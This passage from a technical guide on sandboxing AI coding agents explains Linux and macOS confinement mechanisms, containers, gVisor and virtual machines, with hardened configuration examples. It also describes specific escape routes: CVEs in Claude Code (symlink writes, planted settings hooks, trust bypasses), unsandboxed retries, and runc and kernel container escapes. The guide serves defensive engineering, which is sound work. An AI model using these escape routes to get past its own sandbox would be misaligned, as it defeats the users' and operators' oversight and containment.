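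The bubblewrap project describes its program as a toolkit for building sandboxes, not a ready-made sandbox with its own security policy. An auditor therefore has to read the options the launcher passes to it. For example, if the launcher passes `--bind / /`, the code inside the sandbox can still open every file the account can.

bubblewrap needs permission to create user namespaces, and since version 24.04 Ubuntu has denied this to most programs by default. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to add a security profile that gives the permission to `bwrap` alone. In OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide, the suggested command turns the restriction off for every program on the machine. Anthropic's remedy is better, since user namespaces give ordinary programs access to kernel code that is normally reserved for root, where attackers have found flaws before.

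bubblewrap can also fail inside an ordinary container, which may not let it mount a fresh `/proc`. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting makes it reuse the container's existing one, so sandboxed commands can see the container's other processes. That is acceptable only if the container is already a sufficient boundary and holds no process with a key.

### Landlock file rules

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process restrict itself without root privileges or namespaces. As *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains, the process first creates a set of rules that names the kinds of access to restrict, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to TCP ports. It adds exceptions, such as reading and executing anything under `/usr`, then sets `no_new_privs` and enforces the rules on itself. The kernel then refuses any access of the named kinds that no exception allows.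 Child processes inherit the rules and can add stricter ones but can't remove any.

The rules restrict only the kinds of access they name. A launcher that restricts only writes protects the disk from damage but leaves every key file readable. The process can also keep using files that were already open, so the launcher has to close inherited file descriptors first.

Landlock also closes two of the other routes to credentials. A process under Landlock rules cannot inspect a process outside them, so the code cannot read the host's environment record in `/proc` even if both run under the same account. Since version 9 of its interface, Landlock can block connections to Unix sockets that have a path on disk, such as those of the SSH agent and Docker.

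Older kernels support fewer of these rules. The interface added limits on TCP ports in version 4, on signals in version 6 and on UDP ports in version 10. Salaün advises programs to enforce whatever the running kernel supports, and the example code continues without protection if Landlock is missing. That is sensible for a program, such as a PDF viewer, that adds Landlock as an extra precaution, but a code tool that relies on Landlock to guard credentials should refuse to start instead.

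### A system-call filter and resource limits

File and port rules leave most of the kernel's several hundred system calls available. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at each call to decide whether to allow it, return an error or kill the process. A code tool can block calls that data analysis never needs, such as `mount`, `ptrace` and `keyctl`, which gives access to keys stored in the kernel. Blocking a call also prevents an attacker from using it to reach some kernel code and exploit any flaws there.

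Seccomp cannot replace file rules because its filter can block opening files altogether but cannot allow one file and block another. A program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the file's path, and the filter receives only that address. bubblewrap applies a seccomp filter only if the launcher supplies a compiled one through the `--seccomp` option.

Resource limits stop runaway code from taking the host down. The `prlimit` command can set them before bubblewrap starts:

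```python
limits = ["prlimit", "--as=2000000000", "--fsize=100000000", "--cpu=30"]
subprocess.run(limits + sandbox + ["/usr/bin/python3", "-I", "-c", code],
               env=env, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, timeout=60)
```

Each process gets at most 2 GB of address space and 30 seconds of processor time, and it cannot write a file larger than 100 MB. These limits apply to each process separately, so code that starts ten processes can use ten times as much memory. Linux control groups (cgroups) limit the total that a group of processes can use, and a service open to strangers should use them.

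### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has no namespaces. Its built-in sandbox framework, Seatbelt, checks a process's operations in the kernel against a written profile, and the `sandbox-exec` command starts a program under one. With this profile, a script can neither use the network nor read Ana's Amazon credentials:

```sh
sandbox-exec -p '(version 1) (allow default) (deny network*)
  (deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/.aws"))' python3 script.py
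```

The restrictions also apply to any program the script starts. To keep the example short, the profile is a denylist that begins with `(allow default)`. A profile for a code tool should begin with `(deny default)` and list what Python needs, which takes some trial and error.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex and Gemini CLI run commands through `sandbox-exec`. Apple lists the command as deprecated in its manual, so builders who use it depend on a tool that Apple could remove.

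On a Mac, a program can bypass file and network rules by using Apple Events to make another application act for it. Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events by default. If a user turns on `allowAppleEvents`, sandboxed commands can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt, so Claude Code ignores the setting when it comes from a project's files.

### Sandlock's fixed rules and run-time decisions

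Some rules depend on information that exists only while the code is running. For example, installing packages requires the network, but the tests that follow may not. Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox for agents that appeared in May 2026, handles such cases without root privileges. Wang and Zheng (2026) assign each of its rules to the earliest point at which the system can reliably decide it.

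Many rules can be set before the code starts, including which directories it may read and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock turns these into Landlock rules and a seccomp filter, which the kernel enforces by itself. For decisions that depend on run-time values, such as the address of a new connection, Sandlock uses a supervisor, a task in the launching process outside the sandbox. A seccomp feature pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor, which decides how to handle it. The new process doesn't run any of the model's code until the supervisor is ready. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide reliably, Sandlock denies the operation.

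A supervisor has to make sure that the kernel uses the same value the supervisor checked. Suppose the code tries to connect to an approved server. The supervisor reads the address from the code's memory and approves it. If the supervisor then let the call continue, the kernel would read the address from that memory again, and another thread could have replaced it with an attacker's address in the meantime. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Sandlock avoids it by never letting the original call continue. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, duplicates the code's socket and makes the connection itself with the copied address.

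Sandlock cannot start a program on the code's behalf in the same way, so before it checks a new program's arguments, it freezes every thread and process that could change them. If the system forbids this, for instance because of the Yama security module, Sandlock refuses to start the program.

A developer can supply a function that receives these events and tightens the rules while the code runs. For example, it could cut off the network for the rest of the run once the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using program names as the boundary, because hostile code can rename `curl` or do the same job without it. The function should use the name as a signal and let the kernel or the supervisor enforce the new limit.

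Sandlock can also connect several sandboxes, each with different rights set by the developer. One step might read a payroll file without network access and pass totals to another step that can reach a web service but not the file. However, a hijacked first step could still put salaries into the data it passes on. Sandlock can also hold all the code's file changes in a separate layer, which the developer can inspect and then keep or discard.

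Its resource limits are weaker because the supervisor avoids cgroups and instead adds up the address space that programs request, which misses some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code but recommend cgroups against deliberate attacks. They tested ten cases of permitted and forbidden actions, including file access, connections and excessive memory use, and all ten came out as the rules required. This confirms that the basic rules work, but the tests did not include skilled attackers trying to escape.

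### Startup times

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so sandbox startup time adds up. Wang and Zheng compare Sandlock with four alternatives. Firecracker starts small virtual machines, and gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the code and the host's kernel.

| Mechanism | Approximate startup time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or the similar firejail | 30 ms |
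| Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root privileges | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng timed the command `/bin/echo` on a machine with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18, and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 ms to the bare command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. The experiments they describe cover only the bare command, Sandlock and Docker running as root. The figures for bubblewrap, Firecracker and gVisor are only a rough guide, because Wang and Zheng do not explain how they obtained them and they built one of the products in the comparison.

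At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add about nine seconds of waiting each minute and bubblewrap about one. That matters for a coding agent. In a spreadsheet tool, where importing pandas can take half a second, the difference between 6 and 30 ms is unnoticeable. Sandlock also slows some network traffic when rules name particular hosts, because the supervisor then handles each message. In a test with small messages, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

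Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent program are sound. They exclude kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through timing or shared hardware), attackers who already have administrator rights, and attacks that deliberately exhaust the kernel's resources. Landlock, Seatbelt and bubblewrap also share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat them.

### What Claude Code's shell sandbox covers

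Claude Code builds its sandbox with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Once a user turns the sandbox on, it confines the commands that Claude runs through the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, along with every process they start. These commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds, and can reach the network only through a proxy that checks the destination. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2.

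Much of the agent runs outside the sandbox, including the built-in file tools, hooks and local MCP servers that the file rules also don't cover. Anthropic also lists the built-in web tools, the status line command and a helper command called `apiKeyHelper` as running outside it. Commands that the user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run unsandboxed too. *Harness Engineering* rates this sandbox as moderate and Codex's as the most serious investment among the eleven agents.

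*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that sandboxing works only if it controls all the relevant effects. Its example is IronClaw, an agent that runs tools inside WebAssembly when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through an MCP server.

A flaw in Claude Code let a sandboxed command and an unsandboxed process together write outside the workspace without asking for permission, which neither could do alone. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), the sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. Claude Code's own process, which ran outside the sandbox, then followed the link when it wrote a file.

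A builder whose host process handles files for the agent needs to resolve links before checking a path:

```python
target = (workspace / name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(workspace.resolve()):
    raise PermissionError(name)
```

The host should do this only after the sandboxed code has stopped. Otherwise the code could change a link after the check but before the write, which is the same kind of flaw that Sandlock's supervisor has to avoid.

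A user can put all of Claude Code behind one boundary by running it in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. This covers hooks and file tools but leaves the agent's own key inside the boundary with the code.

### Unsandboxed retries and protected settings

When a command fails in the sandbox, the user's permission mode determines what approval a retry outside it needs. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the retry runs without a prompt. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run.

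Allow rules can approve retries outside the sandbox without the user noticing. If a user has allowed `Bash(curl *)` to avoid repeated prompts, the rule also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox. An "ask" rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` restores the prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, as recommended earlier for the file rules, prevents these retries. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override this user setting.

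`excludedCommands` lists commands that always run outside the sandbox, regardless of the setting above. It is meant for programs such as Docker that cannot work inside the sandbox. If an entry covers a script in the working directory, Claude can edit the script from inside the sandbox and then run it with the user's full access. An entry for `docker compose` carries the same risk because the command takes its instructions from a file in the project.

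Sandboxed code could also escape later by changing a file that another program trusts. Claude Code therefore blocks commands from writing to certain files, even in directories where they can otherwise write. These files include Claude Code's own settings, `.mcp.json`, shell start-up files and Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. `allowWrite` entries cannot override this protection.

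GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) shows why the protection has to cover files that do not exist yet. If a project had no `.claude/settings.json` when Claude Code started, sandboxed code could create one and add a hook, which ran with the user's full access the next time Claude Code started. On Linux, Claude Code now puts an empty read-only file in place of a missing one while a command runs. A later flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), let a malicious repository exploit the handling of Git worktrees (extra working copies of a repository) to overwrite start-up files in the home directory and run code outside Seatbelt.

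### Fewer approval prompts

A boundary also reduces how often an agent has to ask its user for permission. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users paid less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grew. Their 93% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But a user who has just approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one, which could copy a key.

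In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most commands run without a prompt because the boundary limits the damage they can do. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use. This is not evidence that users judge the remaining prompts more carefully, and customers may work differently from Anthropic's staff.

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for macOS, reports anecdotally that most users of coding agents run no sandbox.

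### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code reads some of its settings from the project folder. Because a stranger may have written those settings, it prompts the user to confirm that they trust the folder before it works there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let something in the folder take effect before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and Claude Code ran a hook from the repository's settings file during start-up, before showing the prompt.

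GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records a flaw of this kind, in which code from the project could run before the user accepted. Other programs could cause the same problem. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code ran Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, to check its version number, and Yarn loaded the project's plugins before returning it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes a flaw in Claude Code that could expose a user's API key. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code contacted that address before asking whether the user trusted the project, and the request could contain the key. Neither a sandbox around shell commands nor an environment filter would have prevented this, because the agent itself sent the key.

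Anthropic fixed each of the three reported cases by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before parsing or running the project's configuration. Two later flaws show how hard this rule is to apply everywhere. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to ask the user, so a project could stop it from asking. In NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code used a Git file inside the repository to decide whether the folder was already trusted, so an attacker who knew or guessed the path of a trusted folder could put that path in the file.

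A builder can avoid these flaws by deciding whether to trust a project using only data stored outside it, such as the user's settings and a saved list of trusted folders. The trust prompt also has to be clear. Claude Code used to ask "Do you trust the files in this folder?" without explaining that answering yes allowed it to execute those files. Anthropic reworded the warning, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025).

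| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Project code ran before consent | before 1.0.111 | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Project chose where requests with the API key went | before 2.0.65 | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-25725 | Sandbox did not protect a missing settings file | before 2.1.2 | 2.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Project could turn off the trust question | before 2.1.53 | 2.1.53 |
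| CVE-2026-39861 | Unsandboxed process followed a link made in the sandbox | before 2.1.64 | 2.1.64 |
| CVE-2026-40068 | Trust decision relied on a file in the repository | 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | 2.1.84 |
| CVE-2026-55607 | Confusion over Git worktree paths | 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 | 2.1.163 |

### Codex's sandbox modes

Codex applies a sandbox by default and has one for native Windows as well as for macOS and Linux. OpenAI offers three modes:

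- `read-only` lets Codex inspect files, but it must ask before editing them or running commands.
- `workspace-write` also lets it edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. Network access for these commands is off unless the user enables it.
- `danger-full-access` removes the file and network limits.

A separate approval policy determines when Codex asks the user for permission. With `on-request`, it asks before going beyond the sandbox, and with `never`, it does not ask. The policy is independent of the sandbox mode, so the `workspace-write` limits still apply under `never`. Like Claude Code, Codex allows exceptions, through user-written rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox.

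OpenAI's guide gives `workspace-write` as the default for local work, but the May 2026 OpenAI sample configuration lists `read-only`. A user who depends on either mode should set `sandbox_mode` explicitly. On Linux, Codex runs the first `bwrap` program it finds on the user's `PATH`, so an auditor should check that sandboxed commands cannot write to any `PATH` directory. OpenAI restricts its own staff to `read-only` and `workspace-write` through a `requirements.toml` file, so individual users cannot switch the sandbox off.

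## Choosing between containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt confine code that still runs directly on the host's kernel. A container does the same, although it gives the code its own set of files. A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles most system calls itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel, and a virtual machine runs the code on a separate kernel. The stronger boundaries cost more in startup time, memory or compatibility, so the choice depends on who influences the code and what else is on the host.

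### What a container adds and what it shares

A container starts from an image, a package of files that includes the interpreter and its libraries. When a launcher calls Docker, Docker uses a smaller program called runc to create the namespaces, make the image's files the root of the file system, put the process in a control group, apply a seccomp filter and start the code.

A bubblewrap launcher can set most of the same limits as a container. With a container, though, the builder doesn't have to work out which host directories Python needs, and every machine runs the same package versions. Docker also sets up the control group, which the bubblewrap launcher lacked.

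A container still uses the host's kernel. Whittaker (2026) explains in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that namespaces, control groups and seccomp all rely on that kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can get past them.

### A hardened launch

This launcher runs the model's code in a container with few rights. As before, `code` is the program and `scratch` is the temporary directory:

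```python
import subprocess, uuid

name = "run-" + uuid.uuid4().hex
container = ["docker", "run", "--rm", "--name", name,
             "--user", "10001:10001",
             "--read-only", "--tmpfs", "/tmp:size=64m",
             "--cap-drop", "ALL", "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
             "--network", "none",
             "--pids-limit", "64", "--memory", "1g", "--memory-swap", "1g",
             "--cpus", "1",
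             "--mount", f"type=bind,src={scratch},dst=/work",
             "--workdir", "/work", "python:3.13-slim"]
try:
    subprocess.run(container + ["python", "-I", "-c", code],
                   stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, timeout=60)
finally:
    subprocess.run(["docker", "kill", name], capture_output=True)
```

- `--user` runs the code under an account number that should own nothing on the host. Many images otherwise run as root, and unless Docker uses a user namespace, the host's kernel treats that as the real root account. The launcher has to give account 10001 access to `scratch`.
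- `--read-only` stops the code from changing the image's files, and `--tmpfs` gives it a small writable `/tmp` in memory.
- `--cap-drop ALL` removes all capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority, such as changing a file's owner. Docker leaves a container more than a dozen by default. `no-new-privileges` stops setuid programs from restoring any.
- `--network none` leaves the code with only a loopback interface, through which it can reach nothing outside the container.
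- `--pids-limit`, `--memory` and `--cpus` limit the number of processes, their total memory and their share of the processor. Giving `--memory-swap` the same value as `--memory` stops the code from using swap space on disk as extra memory.
- `--mount` shares one host folder, the scratch directory. The launcher mounts no home directory, credential file or socket.

The `finally` block is necessary because the time limit kills only the `docker` command. The container belongs to the Docker service and would keep running. None of these options limits how much the code writes to `/work`, so a public service should put that folder on a volume with a size limit.

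Access to Docker amounts to root access, so a service can give Docker access only to a small separate program that accepts just the code and its input files. A flaw in the agent then doesn't expose Docker's other options.

### Variables inside the container

A container does not inherit the launcher's environment, so most of the host's keys stay out unless somebody passes them in. The container does nothing to protect a key that somebody does pass:

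```sh
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL \
  -e DEMO_KEY=not-a-real-key python:3.13-slim \
  python -c 'import os; print(os.environ["DEMO_KEY"])'
```

This prints `not-a-real-key`. The same would happen under gVisor or in a virtual machine.

An auditor should check four sources of a container's environment variables. `-e NAME` without a value copies that variable from the launcher's environment. `--env-file .env` passes every variable in a file. An image can contain variables set with `ENV`, and anyone who can download the image can read them. Docker's client also adds any proxy settings in `~/.docker/config.json` to every container it starts, including any password in the proxy's address. Filtering the `docker` command's environment with `env=` does not remove values from the last three sources.

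Printing the variable names from inside the container shows the combined result. In the official Python 3.13 image, the list includes `GPG_KEY`, which, despite its name, holds only the fingerprint of a public key.

### Escapes through excessive privileges and mounts

Known container escapes have four main causes: excessive privileges, a mounted control socket or host folder, a flaw in the container runtime, and a flaw in the shared kernel. The builder can prevent the first two through configuration.

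People often add privileges to make a failing tool work. Docker's `--privileged` option gives a container all capabilities and access to the host's devices, including the disk that holds the credential files. Smaller exceptions can also expose credentials. For example, `--pid host` lets the code see the host's processes and, if its account and privileges match theirs, read their environment variables.

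A builder may mount the Docker socket so that an agent can build images or start a test database. Code with access to the socket can start another container with any privileges and mounts it chooses. A mounted home directory exposes its key files even if the code never escapes the sandbox. A writable project folder lets the code plant a Git hook or similar file for the host to run later. If the agent needs Docker, the builder can give it a virtual machine with its own Docker service instead of the host's socket.

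### Flaws in the container runtime

runc prepares containers with high privileges, so a mistake in that preparation can give the container access to the host. In January 2024, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2024-21626. runc had left a handle to a host directory open while starting a container, and a process could use it to reach the host's files. The cause resembles the inherited file descriptors that Python's `subprocess` closes by default.

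Sarai (2025) announced three more flaws that November in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. To hide sensitive kernel files from a container, runc covers them with the container's own `/dev/null`, an empty device. In CVE-2025-31133, runc did not properly check that this was the real device, so an attacker could replace it with a link to another kernel file. CVE-2025-52565 was a similar flaw in how runc set up the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect runc's own writes to kernel files, which could also disable the container's AppArmor or SELinux protection. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces this last flaw to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw.

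All three attacks need a container with custom mounts, which an untrusted image or Dockerfile (the build instructions for an image) can supply. A spreadsheet tool that always starts the same trusted image is therefore much less exposed than a coding agent that builds whatever Dockerfile it finds in a project. Running the container's processes as a non-root user, or using a user namespace that doesn't map the host's root account, reduces the risk from the first two flaws. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself runs with reduced privileges. The developers of youki and crun, two alternatives to runc, were working on similar flaws, so switching to either would not have avoided the problem.

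### Flaws in the shared kernel

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), disclosed on 29 April 2026, came from a 2017 change to the kernel's encryption interface. It let an unprivileged program alter the kernel's cached copy of any file it could read. Because the host and its containers share that cache, the altered contents could reach programs outside the attacker's container. Docker (2026) explains that an attack needed only a type of socket that Docker's default profile then allowed, and no special capabilities. Dropping capabilities and running as a non-root user would therefore not have blocked the attack.

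Kernel developers committed the fix on 1 April, but CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) found that no distribution had a fixed kernel package on 30 April, when an exploit was already public. Operators could disable the affected kernel module or block its sockets with a seccomp filter.

Docker first tried to block these sockets with its seccomp filter. Version 29.4.2 blocked them in the usual system call, but an older call can also create them, and it passes the socket type through memory that seccomp cannot read. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely, which cut off network access for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that check the socket type when the kernel creates the socket. On a host where neither module is active, a program can still reach the flaw through the older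 call until the operator updates the kernel.

CVE-2026-80521, a timing error in the kernel's cleanup of Unix sockets, is harder to block because many ordinary programs use those sockets. Whittaker reports that kernel developers fixed it on 6 August 2026 and that a security company published a working container escape on 22 September. A day later, Ubuntu still listed versions 24.04 and 26.04 as vulnerable. No attacks had been confirmed, but operators who relied on Ubuntu's standard kernel could not yet install the fix.

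AI systems can now help find flaws like these in mature software. They helped find Copy Fail, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026).

| Flaw | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | 1.1.12 |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 | all known versions before the repair | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 |
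| runc, CVE-2025-52565 | 1.0.0-rc3 and later, before the repair | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Linux, CVE-2026-31431 | kernels built from 2017 until the repair | updated kernel; Docker Engine 29.4.3 reduces exposure |
| Linux, CVE-2026-80521 | kernels without the August 2026 fix, including those of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 in late September | updated kernel |

The runc maintainers no longer support version 1.1 or earlier, so users of those versions need to move to a newer series. Keeping a container host updated is essential, but in both kernel cases an exploit was public before many users could get the update. A service that runs strangers' code therefore needs another barrier besides the host's kernel between that code and the service's credentials.

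### How gVisor answers system calls

When Python opens a file in an ordinary container, it makes a system call and the host's kernel carries it out. Under gVisor, a program called the Sentry intercepts the call and handles it with its own implementation of processes, memory, files and networking. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process on the host, and a seccomp filter blocks all but the limited set of host system calls it needs. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry before exploiting a flaw in a part of the host's kernel that the Sentry doesn't use.

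Docker can start a container this way once an administrator has installed gVisor's runtime, `runsc`. The image can stay the same, so a builder can compare the two by timing the same script:

```sh
time docker run --rm python:3.13-slim python -c 'import json'
time docker run --rm --runtime=runsc python:3.13-slim python -c 'import json'
```

The script should be typical of the tool's real work, because the slowdown varies widely with the workload. A long calculation makes few system calls and should run at close to normal speed. Installing packages or importing a large library opens many files and can take noticeably longer. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) also identifies work with many system calls as the case where the slowdown is high, but gives no measurements. In Sandlock's table of startup times, gVisor took about 200 ms, less than Docker without root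 privileges.

gVisor doesn't support every Linux system call or device. Ordinary Python usually works, but debuggers, unusual file systems and programs that need special hardware may not. An advantage over virtual machines is that gVisor can run without hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud servers don't offer.

### How Firecracker and Kata supply a separate kernel

A virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the code's system calls. The processor's virtualisation features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. A host program called the virtual machine monitor simulates devices for the guest, such as a disk and a network card. To reach the host, code that has taken over the guest kernel must also exploit a flaw in the monitor, the host's virtualisation code or the host systems behind one of the devices.

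Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that provides only a few devices, so it has less code to attack and its machines start quickly. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Preparing the files can take much longer. The full test of Tracekit Box, an open-source sandbox built on Firecracker, took 28.5 seconds, including the image download, boot and 13 checks. A service can avoid most of that wait by storing images in advance and keeping a few machines running.

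Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine. It replaces runc in an existing container system, so the builder can usually keep the same images. Firecracker takes more work because the builder must supply a kernel and disk images and set up communication with the guest.

Each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel, and the host must support hardware virtualisation. On a rented server that is itself a virtual machine, this requires nested virtualisation, which some providers don't offer. But the code gets a real Linux kernel, so compilers, databases and even Docker can run inside.

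On services that use virtual machines, the separate kernel limited Copy Fail to one sandbox. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, attributes E2B's protection to its design. This claim comes from the vendor and deserves some caution, but the mechanism supports it because each guest kernel has its own file cache. A flaw in the guest kernel could still expose any credential inside that guest.

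A virtual machine also needs a safe way to exchange files with the host. Ghosh's launcher copies the project onto a separate disk, leaving out the `.git` directory and known credential files such as `.env`. The sandboxed code's changes come back as a patch, and nothing reaches the user's copy until a separate program has approved every file. Files that could affect later runs, such as automated build instructions, also need the user's explicit consent. The current version doesn't run Firecracker's jailer, a wrapper that confines the virtual machine monitor, so an operator would have to add that protection.

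### PwnEscape and the limits of a virtual machine

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), disclosed in October 2026, let code in a guest attack the host through the guest's virtual network card. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that a guest can attach information to a packet about where the host should write a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. The host's networking code did not check this information properly and could overwrite a part of the packet it had already read. The affected code dated back to 2008, and AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10 were vulnerable. Fixing the flaw requires a kernel update on the host, because updating the guest does not remove it.

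The discoverer of PwnEscape, a Linux kernel vulnerability, repeatedly read host kernel memory from the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company that runs agents' code in Firecracker virtual machines. That memory can contain other programs' data, including credentials. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that full control of a host had been shown only in lab tests. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* later reported a demonstration of a breakout from Firecracker.

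The flaw was in the host's networking code, outside both Firecracker and the kernel's virtualisation system. Tracekit Box gives its guests no network card, only a simple message channel to the host, so they lack the device this attack uses. Builders can do the same by removing every device and shared folder that the code doesn't need. Virtual machines still protect against kernel flaws much better than containers, because the guest can reach far less of the host's kernel. Operators should still keep their most valuable keys off any machine that runs strangers' code.

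### Anthropic's choices for claude.ai and Cowork

Claude.ai runs the code Claude writes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, so the user's own computer isn't at risk. The main dangers are that one customer's code could reach another customer's data or Anthropic's internal systems. Most of the security work before launch therefore went into network configuration, logins between services and the software that manages the containers. The drawback is that Claude cannot use files on the user's computer or keep its own files after the session ends.

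Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, needs access to files on the user's computer. Claude Code can ask developers to approve shell commands, but Cowork's typical user can't be expected to judge them. Anthropic therefore chose a full virtual machine, whose isolation doesn't depend on the user's judgement. It is built with Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The guest can access the workspace folder the user selected and a `.claude` folder, but no other host files. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

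At first, Cowork also ran the agent loop, which calls the model and starts its tools, inside the virtual machine. No process outside the machine could run a command without the sandbox, but if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help fix the problem. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It judges the security effect to be small because the virtual machine still controls which files and connections the code can use.

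This arrangement also suits most code tools, since the agent's own login can stay outside with the loop. However, a program with the user's rights now reads data from the guest and must treat that data as hostile, including any symbolic links in the shared folder. To limit damage to the folder, Anthropic lets users share it as read-only, or as writable without permission to delete.

Anthropic moved local MCP servers to the host as well, because they were hard to audit in the guest, broke when the virtual machine changed and sometimes had to communicate with other programs on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not protect the host from them. The virtual machine also hides the guest's activity from a company's security software.

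Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held up in its products, while a network proxy the company wrote itself failed. This is one company's experience, and PwnEscape shows that established tools have flaws too. Still, Anthropic's experience is a good argument for building a code tool from widely used parts and concentrating review on the new code that connects them.

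### Kubernetes settings

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, starts them in groups called pods. By default, it places a service-account token in each pod. The token is a credential for the Kubernetes control interface, and code in the pod can read it from a file even if the environment is empty. A sandbox rarely needs one. This pod definition follows Podala Narasimha's hardened example, with a few additions:

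```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: session-1
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  restartPolicy: Never
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 300
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 10001
    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: python
    image: registry.example/python@sha256:<digest>
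    command: ["python", "-I", "/work/main.py"]
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: work, mountPath: /work}
    resources:
      limits: {memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 512Mi, cpu: "1"}
    securityContext:
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 512Mi}
```

The launcher still has to put `main.py` in `/work`, for instance with a short set-up container. `runtimeClassName` selects gVisor or Kata instead of runc, using a name the cluster's administrator has defined. The image's digest, a checksum of its contents, ensures that every session runs the same image. `activeDeadlineSeconds` stops the pod after five minutes.

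Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` removes the standard token but not every cloud credential. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a pod whose service account is tied to a cloud role can receive a separate token in another directory. The sandbox's account should therefore have no cloud role and no permissions in the cluster. Kubernetes gives pods network access by default, and this definition does not remove it. Administrators set the process limit separately on each machine.

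The `restricted` Pod Security Standard, a set of rules that Kubernetes can enforce on a whole namespace, rejects privileged pods and those that use the host's namespaces or folders. This protects against a later configuration mistake. (A Kubernetes namespace is a group of resources, unrelated to the Linux feature.)

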